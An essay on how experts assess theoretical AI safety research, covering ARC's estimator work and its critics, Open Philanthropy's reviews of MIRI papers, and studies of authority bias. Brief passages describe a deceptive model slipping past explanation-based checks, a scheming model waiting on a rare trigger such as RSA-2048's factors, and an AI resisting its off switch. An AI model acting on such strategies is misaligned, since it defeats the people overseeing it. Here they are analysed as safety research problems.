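In a deeper network, the values that reach the second hidden layer are correlated and not quite Gaussian. The algorithm describes their distribution using cumulants. The first-order cumulants of a random vector are its means and the second-order ones are its covariances. The higher-order ones are all zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. Cumulants are multilinear, and the algorithm uses this to calculate how a matrix changes them. For a function such as ReLU, it expands the function in Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal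 under the Gaussian distribution, and drops the terms that are small in a wide network. If it tracks cumulants up to order K, its mean squared error is of order 1/nᴷ.

Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs for a mean squared error of ε², and each run takes about n² operations, so the total is about n²/ε². For a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions, Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm achieves a mean squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n/ε²), which is faster by a factor of n. This holds when ε² is at most of order 1/n² but no smaller than some fixed power of 1/n. The result concerns large n and the average over random weights, so it does not guarantee the algorithm's performance on a particular network of a particular size.

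The experiments fill part of that gap. They use ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, though Wu and colleagues believe the proof would extend to it. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, they start to do worse than sampling once K reaches 4. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) notes that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimised the code.

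The test most relevant to safety was estimating the probability of rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 only if its input exceeds 3. Estimating a probability p from N samples gives a relative error of about 1/√(Np), which is worse than guessing zero when p is below 1/N. Using about as many operations as 5,695 samples would take, the algorithm had a relative error of less than 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695.

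The technical quality looks high, and a probabilist could check it. ARC had introduced the general method in 2022, and others had used versions that stop at covariances. The new work extends the method to any order, and its error analysis led to two adjustments. When Wu and colleagues removed the adjustments, the error no longer shrank as the network got wider.

The obvious weakness of ARC's methods is that, by ARC's own account, they break down as networks get deeper. ARC is running a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve them. The first phase used networks of width 256 with 32 layers. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, written with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, describes an entry that used no sampling. Its mean squared error was about four times that of a refined sampling method using the same number of operations. Another entrant,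 in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, called the analytic approach "the wrong branch", and a contestant's survey, *A technique census of Phase 1*, listed methods of this type as "closed as a competitor". That judgment may have been premature, since 504aldo, in *Everything we tried*, later reported ranking about tenth with an estimator based on third-order cumulants.

None of this contradicts the theorem, which holds the depth fixed while the width grows. ARC conjectures that the error depends on the ratio of depth to width, L/n, which was 1/8 in the contest. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 had 96 layers of width 12,288, a ratio of 1/128, so depth may matter less for large models than the contest results suggest. But a language model isn't an MLP, and its weights are far from random.

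### From random networks to safer AI

In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), the researcher Michael Winer sets out how this work is meant to make AI safer. ARC would watch a network's training, record each new structure as it forms, and give this to the estimator as advice. The estimator would then calculate how likely the network is to cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the network to lower that number. The steps have got about this far:

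| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Estimate the average output of a wide random network | Proved for polynomial activations at fixed depth; tested for ReLU |
| Estimate the probability of a rare output from a random network | Tested at width 256 with four layers |
| Match sampling on very deep or narrow random networks | Hoped for |
| Do the same for trained networks | Hoped for, with partial progress when training changes only the last of two layers |
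| Handle real inputs, such as users' messages | Hoped for |
| Define catastrophe so that an estimator can use it | Hoped for |
| Train a network to lower the estimate | Tested on a toy problem |

The toy problem was to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, using estimates instead of samples. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training.

The step to trained networks is crucial. ARC compares its theorem to the base case of an induction, with each step of training as the inductive step, and expects the inductive step to be much harder. A small example shows why. Let X₁, …, Xₖ₋₁ be independent and equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let Xₖ be their product. Any k − 1 of these variables are independent, so every joint cumulant that involves between two and k − 1 of them is zero. The product of all k is always 1, but an algorithm that tracks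 cumulants only up to order k − 1 would estimate its average as 0. Random weights are very unlikely to produce such a pattern, but training easily could, for instance in a network that reacts to a particular combination of k features. The advice would have to specify which high-order cumulants to track.

Winer admits that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and says that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC also thinks it has to watch training from the start, because cryptographers believe that scrambling a finished program can make its structure impossible to recover efficiently.

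Winer calls the definition of good behavior the most neglected part of the agenda. ARC has an optional further idea, mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag outputs that look good for the wrong reasons. He can't say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

### A mathematician's assessment

In 2026, a postdoc in integrable systems who was moving into AI safety assessed whether the programme offered tractable mathematics and whether success would matter. The reviewer disclosed that they had applied to work with ARC through a training scheme and been rejected in the second round. They called the theorem a solid mathematical result but said "the safety payoff is still only a promise". They also pointed out that an efficient estimator could speed up training, so the one concrete result is as much an advance in AI capabilities as in safety.

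The reviewer's most original objection was about data. Winer argues that ARC can safely learn about a network's inputs by sampling, because training has optimised the network to look good to us, while nothing has optimised the inputs that way. But AI systems now write many of the inputs other AI systems receive. The reviewer accepted that sampling would still describe such inputs correctly, but doubted that ARC could learn human preferences from them, as it would need to do to define good behavior.

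They were less convincing about the theorem's limits. They called the Gaussian inputs its obvious limitation and suggested replacing the Hermite polynomials with a family suited to the real distribution. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of messages that people send to a language model, and even if someone had one, the theorem would still be about random weights. A specialist in orthogonal polynomials may naturally notice the assumption that orthogonal polynomials could fix. The table of assumptions makes this mistake less likely because it gives the weights their own row.

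The reviewer thought the whole plan was unlikely to succeed and didn't expect it to produce anything important within a few years. They referred readers to a former insider for the most detailed case against it.

### The insider's critique

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt its agenda. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda: Finding explanations* (2025), he put the chance of the ambitious plan working at about 0% and said his colleagues usually gave it 10–20%.

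Matolcsi worried most that some facts have no explanation inside the network. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and an explanation of the model has to take that as given. But an explanation could also take as given that the model behaves well whenever we ask it to, and a deceptive model could then go unnoticed. At the time, ARC planned to score explanations by how well they covered the important things, and to search for a high-scoring one on a limited computing budget. Matolcsi imagined a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. If the scoring rule rewarded deep explanations, the search might use up its computing budget rediscovering Newton's theory before it reached the deception. He knew of no rule that would avoid this.

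Matolcsi also had a mathematical doubt, which came from the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture is that for every multiple of 4 there is a square matrix of that size with entries ±1 and orthogonal rows. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but ARC's researchers couldn't find a simple heuristic argument for it. This more or less committed ARC to believing that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple explanation, which he found awkward in the foundations of a safety agenda.

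Another of his objections was that a scheming model could wait for an extremely rare signal, such as the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is currently too hard to factor. A random string of the right length has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁸ of being one of those factors. An estimator could output that probability correctly, and the model would still be dangerous if somebody later found the factors.

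ARC's *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommended Matolcsi's posts, and ARC had supported him in writing them. Hilton agreed that the plan was extremely daunting. He thought the best case for ARC was a more limited goal, a formal theory of heuristic arguments good enough to apply to neural networks. He thought such a theory would probably be useful for something. Matolcsi answered that even this would run into facts like "Obama" following "Barack". After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic use in alignment could avoid such facts.

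In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that the plan had changed. ARC now aims to explain everything in a purely computational system, and takes facts as given only when they come from an unknown source of data. It no longer needs a rule for what to explain first, because it wants one explanation, about as large as the network, that builds up during training and helps with any typical question. As a test, the researcher proposed that ARC should be able to calculate how much a chess program's chances of winning fall when it loses its queen, more accurately than by playing out a set of games.

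This answers the budget objection by promising much more, as the researcher acknowledged. It also makes the programme easier to refute, which is an improvement. Matolcsi said he no longer followed the work closely enough to engage with the update, so his estimate of 0% applies to the plan before ARC revised it.

Christiano's own estimate isn't far from the one Matolcsi's colleagues gave. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He is fairly confident that explanations exist, but puts the chance that finding them is feasible below 50%. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, which he considers an exceptionally large reduction for a small organisation. If the programme is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within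 a year.

### Which verdicts needed an insider?

An outside mathematician could have judged the technical quality without help. They could also have seen from reading the theorem that it covers only random weights, a fixed depth and an average over networks. They could have worked out that low-order cumulants can miss the kind of structure that training creates, and that the matching sampling principle lacks a definition. The Hadamard objection is mathematical, and an outsider may be better placed than ARC's staff to say whether a simple heuristic argument exists.

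They would have needed help judging how likely the later steps were to work. Whether trained networks have structure that a short explanation can capture is partly an empirical question that nobody has answered yet. Practical facts that a mathematician couldn't learn from the theorems matter too. Matolcsi mentions that if a company only refined an old network instead of training a new one, ARC couldn't have watched the training from the start, and he thought ARC regarded this as possibly fatal to its plans.

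Also, only insiders could report which questions ARC kept postponing and what odds its staff gave in private. But Matolcsi admits that his inside knowledge was limited. He volunteered to write up the agenda soon after he joined, but kept putting it off because he could never describe the plan in a way that sounded right to Christiano.

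## What did expert reviewers make of MIRI's papers?

In 2013 Yudkowsky wanted an eminent authority to skim one MIRI paper. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy arranged a much more thorough review, because it was deciding how much money to give MIRI and found the institute's work especially hard to evaluate. It asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months, recruited twelve people to review them, and published many of the reviews along with its own conclusions.

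All five results came from agent foundations, MIRI's research programme on mathematical models of ideal reasoning and decision-making:

- *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* describes a way for a proof assistant to reason about its own proofs.
- *Inductive Coherence* is about giving probabilities to mathematical statements in a way that respects the logical relations between them.
- *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), is about predicting the results of computations that are too large to run.
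- *Optimal Predictors* was an unfinished draft about approximation algorithms.
- Logical induction was a new result that MIRI had not yet written up.

### Who judged what

Nick Beckstead, who had asked for a realistic example in the 2013 thread, led the investigation and divided the questions between two groups. He asked the first group, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, all anonymous, to assess the arguments, how novel the results were, how hard they were to get, and how much they improved our understanding of reasoning with limited computing power. He asked only the second group, four technical advisers, whether the results would reduce the risk from AI. The advisers were Christiano, Steinhardt, Christopher Olah of Google Brain and Dario Amodei of OpenAI. Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand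 MIRI's agenda and why it might matter. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

This nearly separates technical quality from significance. A professor who studies online learning can judge whether a theorem in that field is new without having an opinion on superintelligence.

The choice of papers probably hurt MIRI. At Open Philanthropy's request, the selection favoured work by newer staff. Soares regarded *Inductive Coherence* and the unbounded-delays paper as a single result, because the interesting part, to him, was that the simplest methods for achieving their two aims seemed incompatible, but the reviewers assessed each paper on its own. The five papers did not include the one Soares thought most likely to impress the reviewers, which solved a problem in game theory. MIRI considered logical induction more impressive than its older work, but had asked Open Philanthropy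 to keep it confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it and no outside experts did.

### The verdict and the grant

In Open Philanthropy's summary, both groups found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The HOL paper was an exception, and opinions of *Optimal Predictors* varied widely. The advisers generally didn't believe that solving the agenda's problems was crucial to reducing the risk from AI, though some thought it could help. They agreed most strongly that this research was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced AI that transformed the world within 20 years.

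Open Philanthropy also asked the advisers about the output as a whole. It concluded that an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might have produced about as much in one to three years, and that a supervised student would have been substantially more productive. The comparison covers a selection of papers, so it doesn't measure the whole institute's productivity. Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI who debated the review with Soares online, thought the comparison was harsh for that reason. It also measures how much work the results took rather than their importance, since a graduate student can spend two years on something important.

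Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000. It wrote that one could make a case for any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year. Most of its reasons for the grant had little to do with the theorems. MIRI had worked on AI risk when few others did and had explained early on why it might be hard to give an AI the right values. MIRI might also bring more technical people into the field, and its staff had spent a lot of time on the review. Open Philanthropy also doubted its own verdict, partly because Christiano, the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI.

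A careful funder reviewed MIRI's papers and then gave MIRI half a million dollars. In announcing the grant, MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" and said the criticisms were, in general, reasonable. The grant was not an endorsement of the papers, though someone who knew only about the review and the grant would probably take it as one.

### High marks for quality, low marks for relevance

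The HOL paper shows why it was worth asking the two groups different questions. HOL stands for higher-order logic, the language of a family of proof assistants. As the tiling agents paper had found, a system can't simply trust every proof in its own logic. The HOL paper gets around this with very large sets called inaccessible cardinals. If HOL can prove a statement by assuming that n of them exist, the system may conclude that the statement is true provided that n + 1 exist. Each level of self-trust uses up one cardinal, so the designer has to decide in advance how many levels to allow.

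In Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), the outside reviewer was impressed and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. The reviewer called the results an important milestone toward analysing systems that have some understanding of themselves, but pointed out that nobody had yet tried the method on an actual self-updating program.

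One adviser thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but felt "really unexcited about this as safety research". This adviser expected AI systems to rely on heuristics and use logic only when it helped, so they thought a problem about systems that trust proofs would hardly ever arise. Another adviser also doubted that the problem would matter in practice, but considered the paper about as promising as other safety research. If Open Philanthropy had asked each reviewer for a single mark, it would have lost the most useful part of the reviews, which was the distinction between how good the work was and how much it would help with safety.

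The division between the groups wasn't perfect. Outside reviewers repeatedly asked why anyone would want these results. One pointed out that the algorithm in *Inductive Coherence* takes doubly exponential time, and that someone who stops it early probably can't tell how close its answer is to the final one. Soares replied that MIRI was looking for an ideal method, and that the existing ideals can't be computed at all. He took the doubly exponential running time mainly as a sign that the method was computable, which he considered progress.

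The advisers had a different difficulty. They weren't sure why MIRI thought the work was relevant. The form asked how MIRI connected each paper with risks from AI. The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* gave no answer, and thought it very possible that they had misjudged the result. The adviser who reviewed the unbounded-delays paper speculated about MIRI's reasons. Soares had predicted that most of the advisers would be unsure about this, so their verdict on relevance deserves less weight than their credentials suggest.

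### A day or two, or a month or two?

Outside reviewers disagreed most sharply about the difficulty of the unbounded-delays paper. One thought a postdoc or junior professor with the right background could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks but would need a month or two to write a formally correct argument. The other thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could derive the main results in "a day or two". Soares later wrote that MIRI had finished the proof in less than a week.

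The reviewers also disagreed about what was already known. The reviewer who said "a day or two" knew of no other paper on unbounded delays. The other named a 2013 paper whose main theorem covers unbounded delays that don't grow too fast.

The reviewer who gave the more generous estimate had found gaps in the proof of Lemma 7, on which the main theorem depends. A probabilist could follow the objections without knowing any AI. The proof bounds the probability that a random quantity exceeds a fixed threshold, then applies the bound to a threshold that is itself random. For example, the chance of rolling at least 6 on a die is 1/6, but if the threshold is whatever we roll, the chance of reaching it is 1. The proof also deals with a sequence of predictions whose length is random. If the sequence has a kth term, we know it didn't stop earlier, and this could change the odds of the outcome at that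 term.

The reviewer suspected that the proof could be repaired with considerable effort, and suggested how to deal with the random threshold. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his co-author Jessica Taylor posted clarifications. Soares had said beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. Nobody did, but neither outside reviewer was satisfied that the paper had proved it.

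### The coins that defeat the standard method

The reviewer who found the gaps also asked why the paper had ignored the simplest algorithm, the exponentially weighted average, which combines the predictions of several forecasters. A forecaster whose total loss so far is L gets a weight proportional to e^(−ηL), for some fixed η > 0, so those that do badly soon have almost no influence. The reviewer expected this algorithm to handle delays as well as any other. Soares replied that it fails on an example in the paper.

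In the example by Garrabrant and colleagues, forecasters predict a series of fair coin flips. They predict the first flip once before seeing the result, the second ten times, the third 100 times, and so on. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of p loses (1 − p)² if the coin lands heads and p² if it lands tails. The best prediction is always ½, which loses ¼ each time. A gambler who is always certain of heads loses either 0 or 1 each time.

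After four coins, each forecaster has made 1,111 predictions, 1,000 of them about the fourth coin. If that coin lands heads, the gambler has lost at most 111, while the sensible forecaster has lost about 278. With η = 0.1, the gambler's weight is then at least 17 million times the sensible forecaster's. So in each of the 10,000 predictions about the fifth coin, the weighted average gives heads a probability of nearly 1. Its expected loss is about ½ per prediction, twice the sensible forecaster's. If the fourth coin lands tails, a second gambler who always bets on tails gets almost all the weight instead. More coins don't help, because the latest coin always accounts for at least nine tenths of the predictions so far.

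Giving the nth prediction a weight proportional to 1/n makes every coin count about equally in this example, but it doesn't fix the problem in general. If the kth coin comes up for prediction 10^(10^k) times, each coin again counts about ten times as much as the one before, and the gamblers can win again. The paper's algorithm compares two forecasters only on a sequence of predictions, each made after they learned the result of the one before. That sequence includes at most one prediction per coin, so luck averages out and the sensible forecaster wins.

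Soares was right about this, as any mathematician can confirm with a few lines of arithmetic. The reviewer was an expert on online learning, and the example was in the paper.

The other outside reviewer doubted a different use of the example. Regret is a forecaster's total loss minus that of the best rival, and the paper uses the coins to show that even the best possible forecaster can have high average regret. The reviewer believed that its expected regret would vanish. The answer depends on when we choose the best rival. If we choose it after averaging each rival's loss over all possible flips, no rival beats the sensible forecaster, and its regret is zero. If we choose the rival that did best on the actual flips and average afterwards, one of the gamblers is always well ahead when a coin has just been revealed, and the regret is at least 0.15 per prediction. The current version of the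 paper uses the second definition. The reviewer is right under the first, but that doesn't solve the problem with the exponentially weighted average, which uses actual losses.

### Would useful work have looked impressive?

Before the reviews came in, Yudkowsky had already responded to the criticism that MIRI's work was "unimpressive." In the email that Soares attached to his comments, Yudkowsky wrote that the simple core of a useful safety technique might take three paragraphs to explain, and that any reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for five years would think "Oh I could have thought of that." He regarded a proof that looked hard as a sign that MIRI was still confused about the subject.

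Yudkowsky's example was the off switch. People used to joke that an AI's off switch might be dangerous to the person holding it, since the AI would have a reason to stop them. Stuart Armstrong, another safety researcher, turned this into a proposal for making an AI indifferent to whether anyone presses the switch. People at MIRI showed that the proposal failed completely, but Yudkowsky still counted it as a lot of progress, because anybody who has seen it fail knows there is a problem to solve.

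Yudkowsky was right that a result's difficulty is weak evidence of its value. Estimates such as "a day or two" also leave out the work of stating the problem. Soares later argued that the impressive step was noticing that there were two separate abilities to formalise and that the obvious ways of getting them conflicted. But many simple results look simple because they have no substance. If reviewers find both useful and useless work obvious, we need another way to tell them apart, such as whether the work led to anything further.

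### What can a middling review show?

Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the reviews before anyone wrote them, so that Open Philanthropy would know what to make of the results. Soares gave probabilities for each of the four written papers, with the warning that he hadn't thought about them very hard:

| Paper | Bad | Middling | Good | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Little enthusiasm from either reviewer |
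| Unbounded delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Gaps in the proofs, and little significance |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

He predicted the reviews of *Inductive Coherence* well. He expected most reviewers to say that the mathematics was correct but perhaps not hard, and that they didn't quite understand what problem the paper was meant to solve. His prediction for the HOL paper, which got the best review of all, was less accurate, though with a single reviewer an outcome with a 10% chance can easily happen.

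A prediction like this also helps us decide how much a review should change our minds. Soares believed that MIRI was making progress, so we can read his numbers for *Inductive Coherence* as the chances of each kind of review if he was right. We also need the chances if MIRI was making no progress, which he didn't give. Suppose, purely for illustration, that they were 10% good, 55% middling and 35% bad. Dividing one chance by the other gives a likelihood ratio, by which we multiply the odds that MIRI was making progress:

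| Review | If progress | If no progress | Likelihood ratio | Probability of progress, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 10% | 2 | 67% |
| Middling | 60% | 55% | 1.09 | 52% |
| Bad | 20% | 35% | 0.57 | 36% |

A middling review is very weak evidence. It would take eight independent ones to count for as much as one good review. Whether a middling review counts for or against MIRI also depends on the invented numbers. If useless work got middling reviews 65% of the time, the ratio would be 0.92 and a middling review would count slightly against MIRI.

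MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. Open Philanthropy reported this prediction but saw no compelling alternative to the reviews. It is to MIRI's credit that it made the prediction before the reviews. If experts would be unimpressed either way, their indifference isn't evidence against MIRI, but MIRI then has to show its progress some other way.

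### Logical induction

MIRI's best reply to the reviewers was logical induction, a result most of them hadn't seen. MIRI said that the two papers the reviewers liked least had led directly to it. The result was published that September in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), a paper of about 130 pages.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for uncertainty about mathematical facts. If A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Then 1 + 1 = 2 logically implies that the digit is a 7, so a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. But someone who hasn't computed the digit should give this a probability of about 10%.

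Logical induction gets this right by requiring that no efficient trader with limited risk can make unlimited profits in its market. A share pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price is the statement's probability. If about a tenth of the distant digits of π were 7s, but shares in "this digit is 7" kept selling for 30 cents, a trader could make unlimited profits by selling them. The prices must therefore settle near 10 cents, provided that there is no efficient way to predict the digits.

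The main difficulty is finding prices that traders can't exploit. Suppose there is one statement and one trader, who buys a(p) shares when the price is p, where a is continuous and a negative number means selling. If a(0) ≤ 0, a price of 0 works, because the trader can't profit by giving shares away. If a(1) ≥ 0, a price of 1 works, because the trader can't profit by paying the full dollar. Otherwise a changes sign between 0 and 1, so by the intermediate value theorem there is a price at which the trader does nothing. For many statements at once, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist. The algorithm combines all the efficient traders into one large trading firm and sets prices that the firm can't exploit.

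Garrabrant and colleagues prove that many other desirable properties follow from this one requirement. The prices are logically consistent in the limit, and they often reflect patterns long before anyone proves them. The reasoner also learns to trust its own future beliefs without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. But the guarantees are asymptotic, with poor bounds on how long they take to apply. The researchers call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

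Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, explained the logical induction paper on a blog for mathematicians and said he was excited about its ideas. The philosopher David Corfield asked in the comments whether it had anything to do with how mathematicians actually come to believe conjectures, which is often by analogy. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the paper's authors, replied that if an efficient procedure can list two families of statements that tend to be true or false together, a logical inductor will learn the connection. Another commenter doubted that many real analogies take that form, and Benson-Tilsen agreed.

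Aaronson (2016), in *Stuff That's Happened*, called the paper sophisticated and hoped it would get the attention it deserved. One of his readers, Matt Leifer, thought it solved a pseudo-problem. He argued that a bet is irrational only if you believe it is certain to lose, so a mathematician who doesn't know whether a conjecture is true can rationally bet on it. Even if he is right, the mathematician still has no guidance on which odds to choose.

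Lewis objected that the people blogging about logical induction were already in MIRI's sphere of influence or had worked there. Soares answered that MIRI had never worked with Aaronson, though they were on good terms. Yuan had been an unpaid intern in 2013 and had occasionally tutored MIRI's staff. So Lewis was right about Yuan, but his objection was weaker for Aaronson, who had doubted the value of MIRI's work in 2013. Readers could check the mathematics Yuan explained, so his ties matter mainly for how much weight to give his enthusiasm. Neither he nor Aaronson said that the result would make AI safer.

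### Dewey's assessment

In 2017 Dewey published his own view of the part of MIRI's agenda that the reviewers had examined. After all those hours, he still had trouble getting crisp reasons for the work from MIRI. The best argument he could make for it was a general one, that without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason, we will make many mistakes in designing an AI, and even small mistakes could be disastrous if the AI is sufficiently advanced.

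He agreed with much of this. But he knew of no case in which anyone had used a complete set of axioms for ideal reasoning to predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He thought a mature version of MIRI's theory had about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build safe AI, if researchers did little other safety work. He thought training AI systems to reason in ways that people approve of was more promising, and he lowered his estimate to around 10% to account for such alternatives. That was still enough for him to want some of the work to continue, at about MIRI's existing size.

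Dewey also considered whether the reviewers had marked MIRI down for being outside academia and writing in an unusual style. He thought this explained only part of their reaction, because their summaries of the papers were generally accurate and some reviewers praised the HOL paper. A reader can test a hostile review in the same way, by checking whether the reviewer stated the paper's question correctly.

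He didn't treat a lack of supporters as conclusive, though. MIRI's work on decision theory had few advocates among professional philosophers either, but he was fairly sure it was good, mainly because the few philosophers he knew who had seriously studied it thought so. He had no comparable group of experts to vouch for the work on ideal reasoning.

Soares took much of the blame for the long misunderstanding. Halfway through the process, Dewey wrote up what he thought MIRI was saying, and Soares discovered that many ideas he thought he had explained had come across quite differently. But Lewis thought that if someone as sympathetic as Dewey could study the work for 100 hours without seeing its value, MIRI looked more like "a mystical tradition than a research group". He thought the simpler explanation was that the research wasn't very good.

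Lewis had also bet Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would be no more favourable than the last.

### One very positive review

He lost. Later in 2017, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, and the $1,000 also went to MIRI. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, the grant was conditional on MIRI raising the same amount from other supporters.

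Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons. First, it had made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement of MIRI. Second, it had received a very positive review of logical induction from a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and regarded as outstanding in the field. It had not previously found anyone with comparable qualifications who was so excited about MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical given its advisers' opinions on balance, but it now saw a much stronger case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable".

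A philosopher of science asked Open Philanthropy what criteria it had used to award the grant. It replied that its assessment rested largely on the reviewer's reasoning, and it didn't have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's identity. The philosopher then argued publicly that this was the wrong way to award such a large sum, because a single reviewer can be biased or have a blind spot. The philosopher said a funder should ask a panel, invite competing proposals, look at the applicants' publications, and pay in stages as they show results.

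People who defended the grant made several replies:

- Open Philanthropy looks for rare, very large successes, and has said openly that it doesn't expect to justify every decision in writing.
- Most of the case for the grant was in the long 2016 report, and the new announcement only had to explain what had changed.
- The field was so new that no established group of experts could judge it.
- MIRI had published more than the philosopher realised. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) had put out a short version of the result, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, and a commenter pointed out that MIRI had presented part of the work at a respectable conference.

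The philosopher answered the point about experts with the example of Alfred Wegener, who proposed continental drift in 1912. Geologists could reasonably have doubted his idea and still seen that it was worth pursuing. Likewise, specialists could judge whether MIRI's methods suited its goals before anyone knew whether the programme would succeed. This is a good answer, because Open Philanthropy's review had just shown that qualified people could say useful things about MIRI's papers. The 2016 papers had several reviewers each, and most of what they wrote is public, but the review that helped bring in $3.75 million is secret.

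A panel might not have served Open Philanthropy better, since a funder that backs long shots may reasonably care more about one excellent researcher's enthusiasm than about an average opinion. But an outsider can learn very little from the review, because we don't know whether the reviewer admired the theorem or expected it to make AI safer, or how many people Open Philanthropy had approached. If it had shown a mediocre result to ten able researchers, each with an independent 10% chance of loving it, there would have been about a 65% chance that at least one did.

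### The programme since then

People who work on logical uncertainty still admire the theorem. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of the subject, and Levine's 2026 survey presents it to mathematicians who might join the field. These people are praising the mathematics and already care about the problem it solves, so their praise doesn't answer the advisers' doubts about relevance.

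Those doubts have grown stronger. In 2016 the advisers thought MIRI's research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, all the leading AI systems use deep learning, and they are already changing how people do mathematics and write software. Agent foundations still attracts researchers, including the new team at Resolution, though the team member who announced it shares some of these doubts.

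## How reliable are experts' verdicts on significance?

MIRI's reviewers disagreed widely about how hard one paper's results were to get. Experiments on other kinds of research suggest that this much disagreement is normal, and that an expert's verdict depends on who wrote the work and how close it is to the expert's own work. Most of these experiments measured ratings or acceptance decisions, and some studies tracked later citations, but none measured whether a paper made anything safer.

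### When a famous name matters

In *The Effect of Authority on the Persuasiveness of Mathematical Arguments* (2009), Inglis and Mejia-Ramos tested whether a famous name makes an argument more convincing. In their first experiment, 190 research mathematicians and 194 undergraduates read three arguments online and rated how far each persuaded them, from 0% to 100%. For each argument, participants were randomly assigned to see its source or not.

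The first argument came from the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers. The digits of π seem to behave like random digits, so a million sevens in a row should turn up somewhere. The second was a picture by J. E. Littlewood, showing that repeatedly applying a continuous increasing function takes every point of an interval to a fixed point. The third was a textbook proof by induction. A second experiment, with 71 mathematicians in the United States, replaced the textbook proof with a harder one by George Pólya. A third, with 214 mathematicians, told them to use only the information in the argument. The researchers' average ratings, without and then with the source, were:

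| Argument | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gowers, informal | 36 → 46 | 28 → 40 | 24 → 36 |
| Littlewood, picture | 36 → 53 | 40 → 64 | 36 → 48 |
| Textbook, proof | 82 → 80 | not used | 90 → 84 |
| Pólya, proof | not used | 79 → 79 | not used |

The names added 10 to 24 points to the two informal arguments but made no significant difference to the proofs. Littlewood's name didn't help his picture with the students either. Many of them had learned that a picture is not a proof, and one called proving things with a graph "a cardinal sin". Inglis and Mejia-Ramos concluded that a name matters only when the argument leaves the reader uncertain. They expected names to matter for proofs that are too long or hard to check, but did not test this. But in a much smaller interview study, *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians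 evaluated identical arguments differently depending on whether the supposed author was a mathematician or a student.

A theoretical safety paper usually combines a proof with an informal argument that its model fits real AI systems. If the result carries over to such papers, an author's fame will have little effect on how an outside mathematician judges a short proof, but a large effect on how they judge the model's fit.

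That can be rational. One participant reasoned that a reputable mathematician would have mentioned any evidence to the contrary. This makes sense for the digits of π, because Gowers would probably know of such evidence. But a Fields medallist who is new to AI may not know the evidence against a claim about neural networks, so their silence is much weaker evidence that the claim is true.

### Do mathematicians agree about good proofs?

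In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, Inglis and Aberdein asked a group of mathematicians to assess one proof for its aesthetics, intricacy, precision and utility. The mathematicians disagreed widely about all four. Utility is the closest of these to significance, though a proof useful to mathematicians may be no use to anyone building an AI system.

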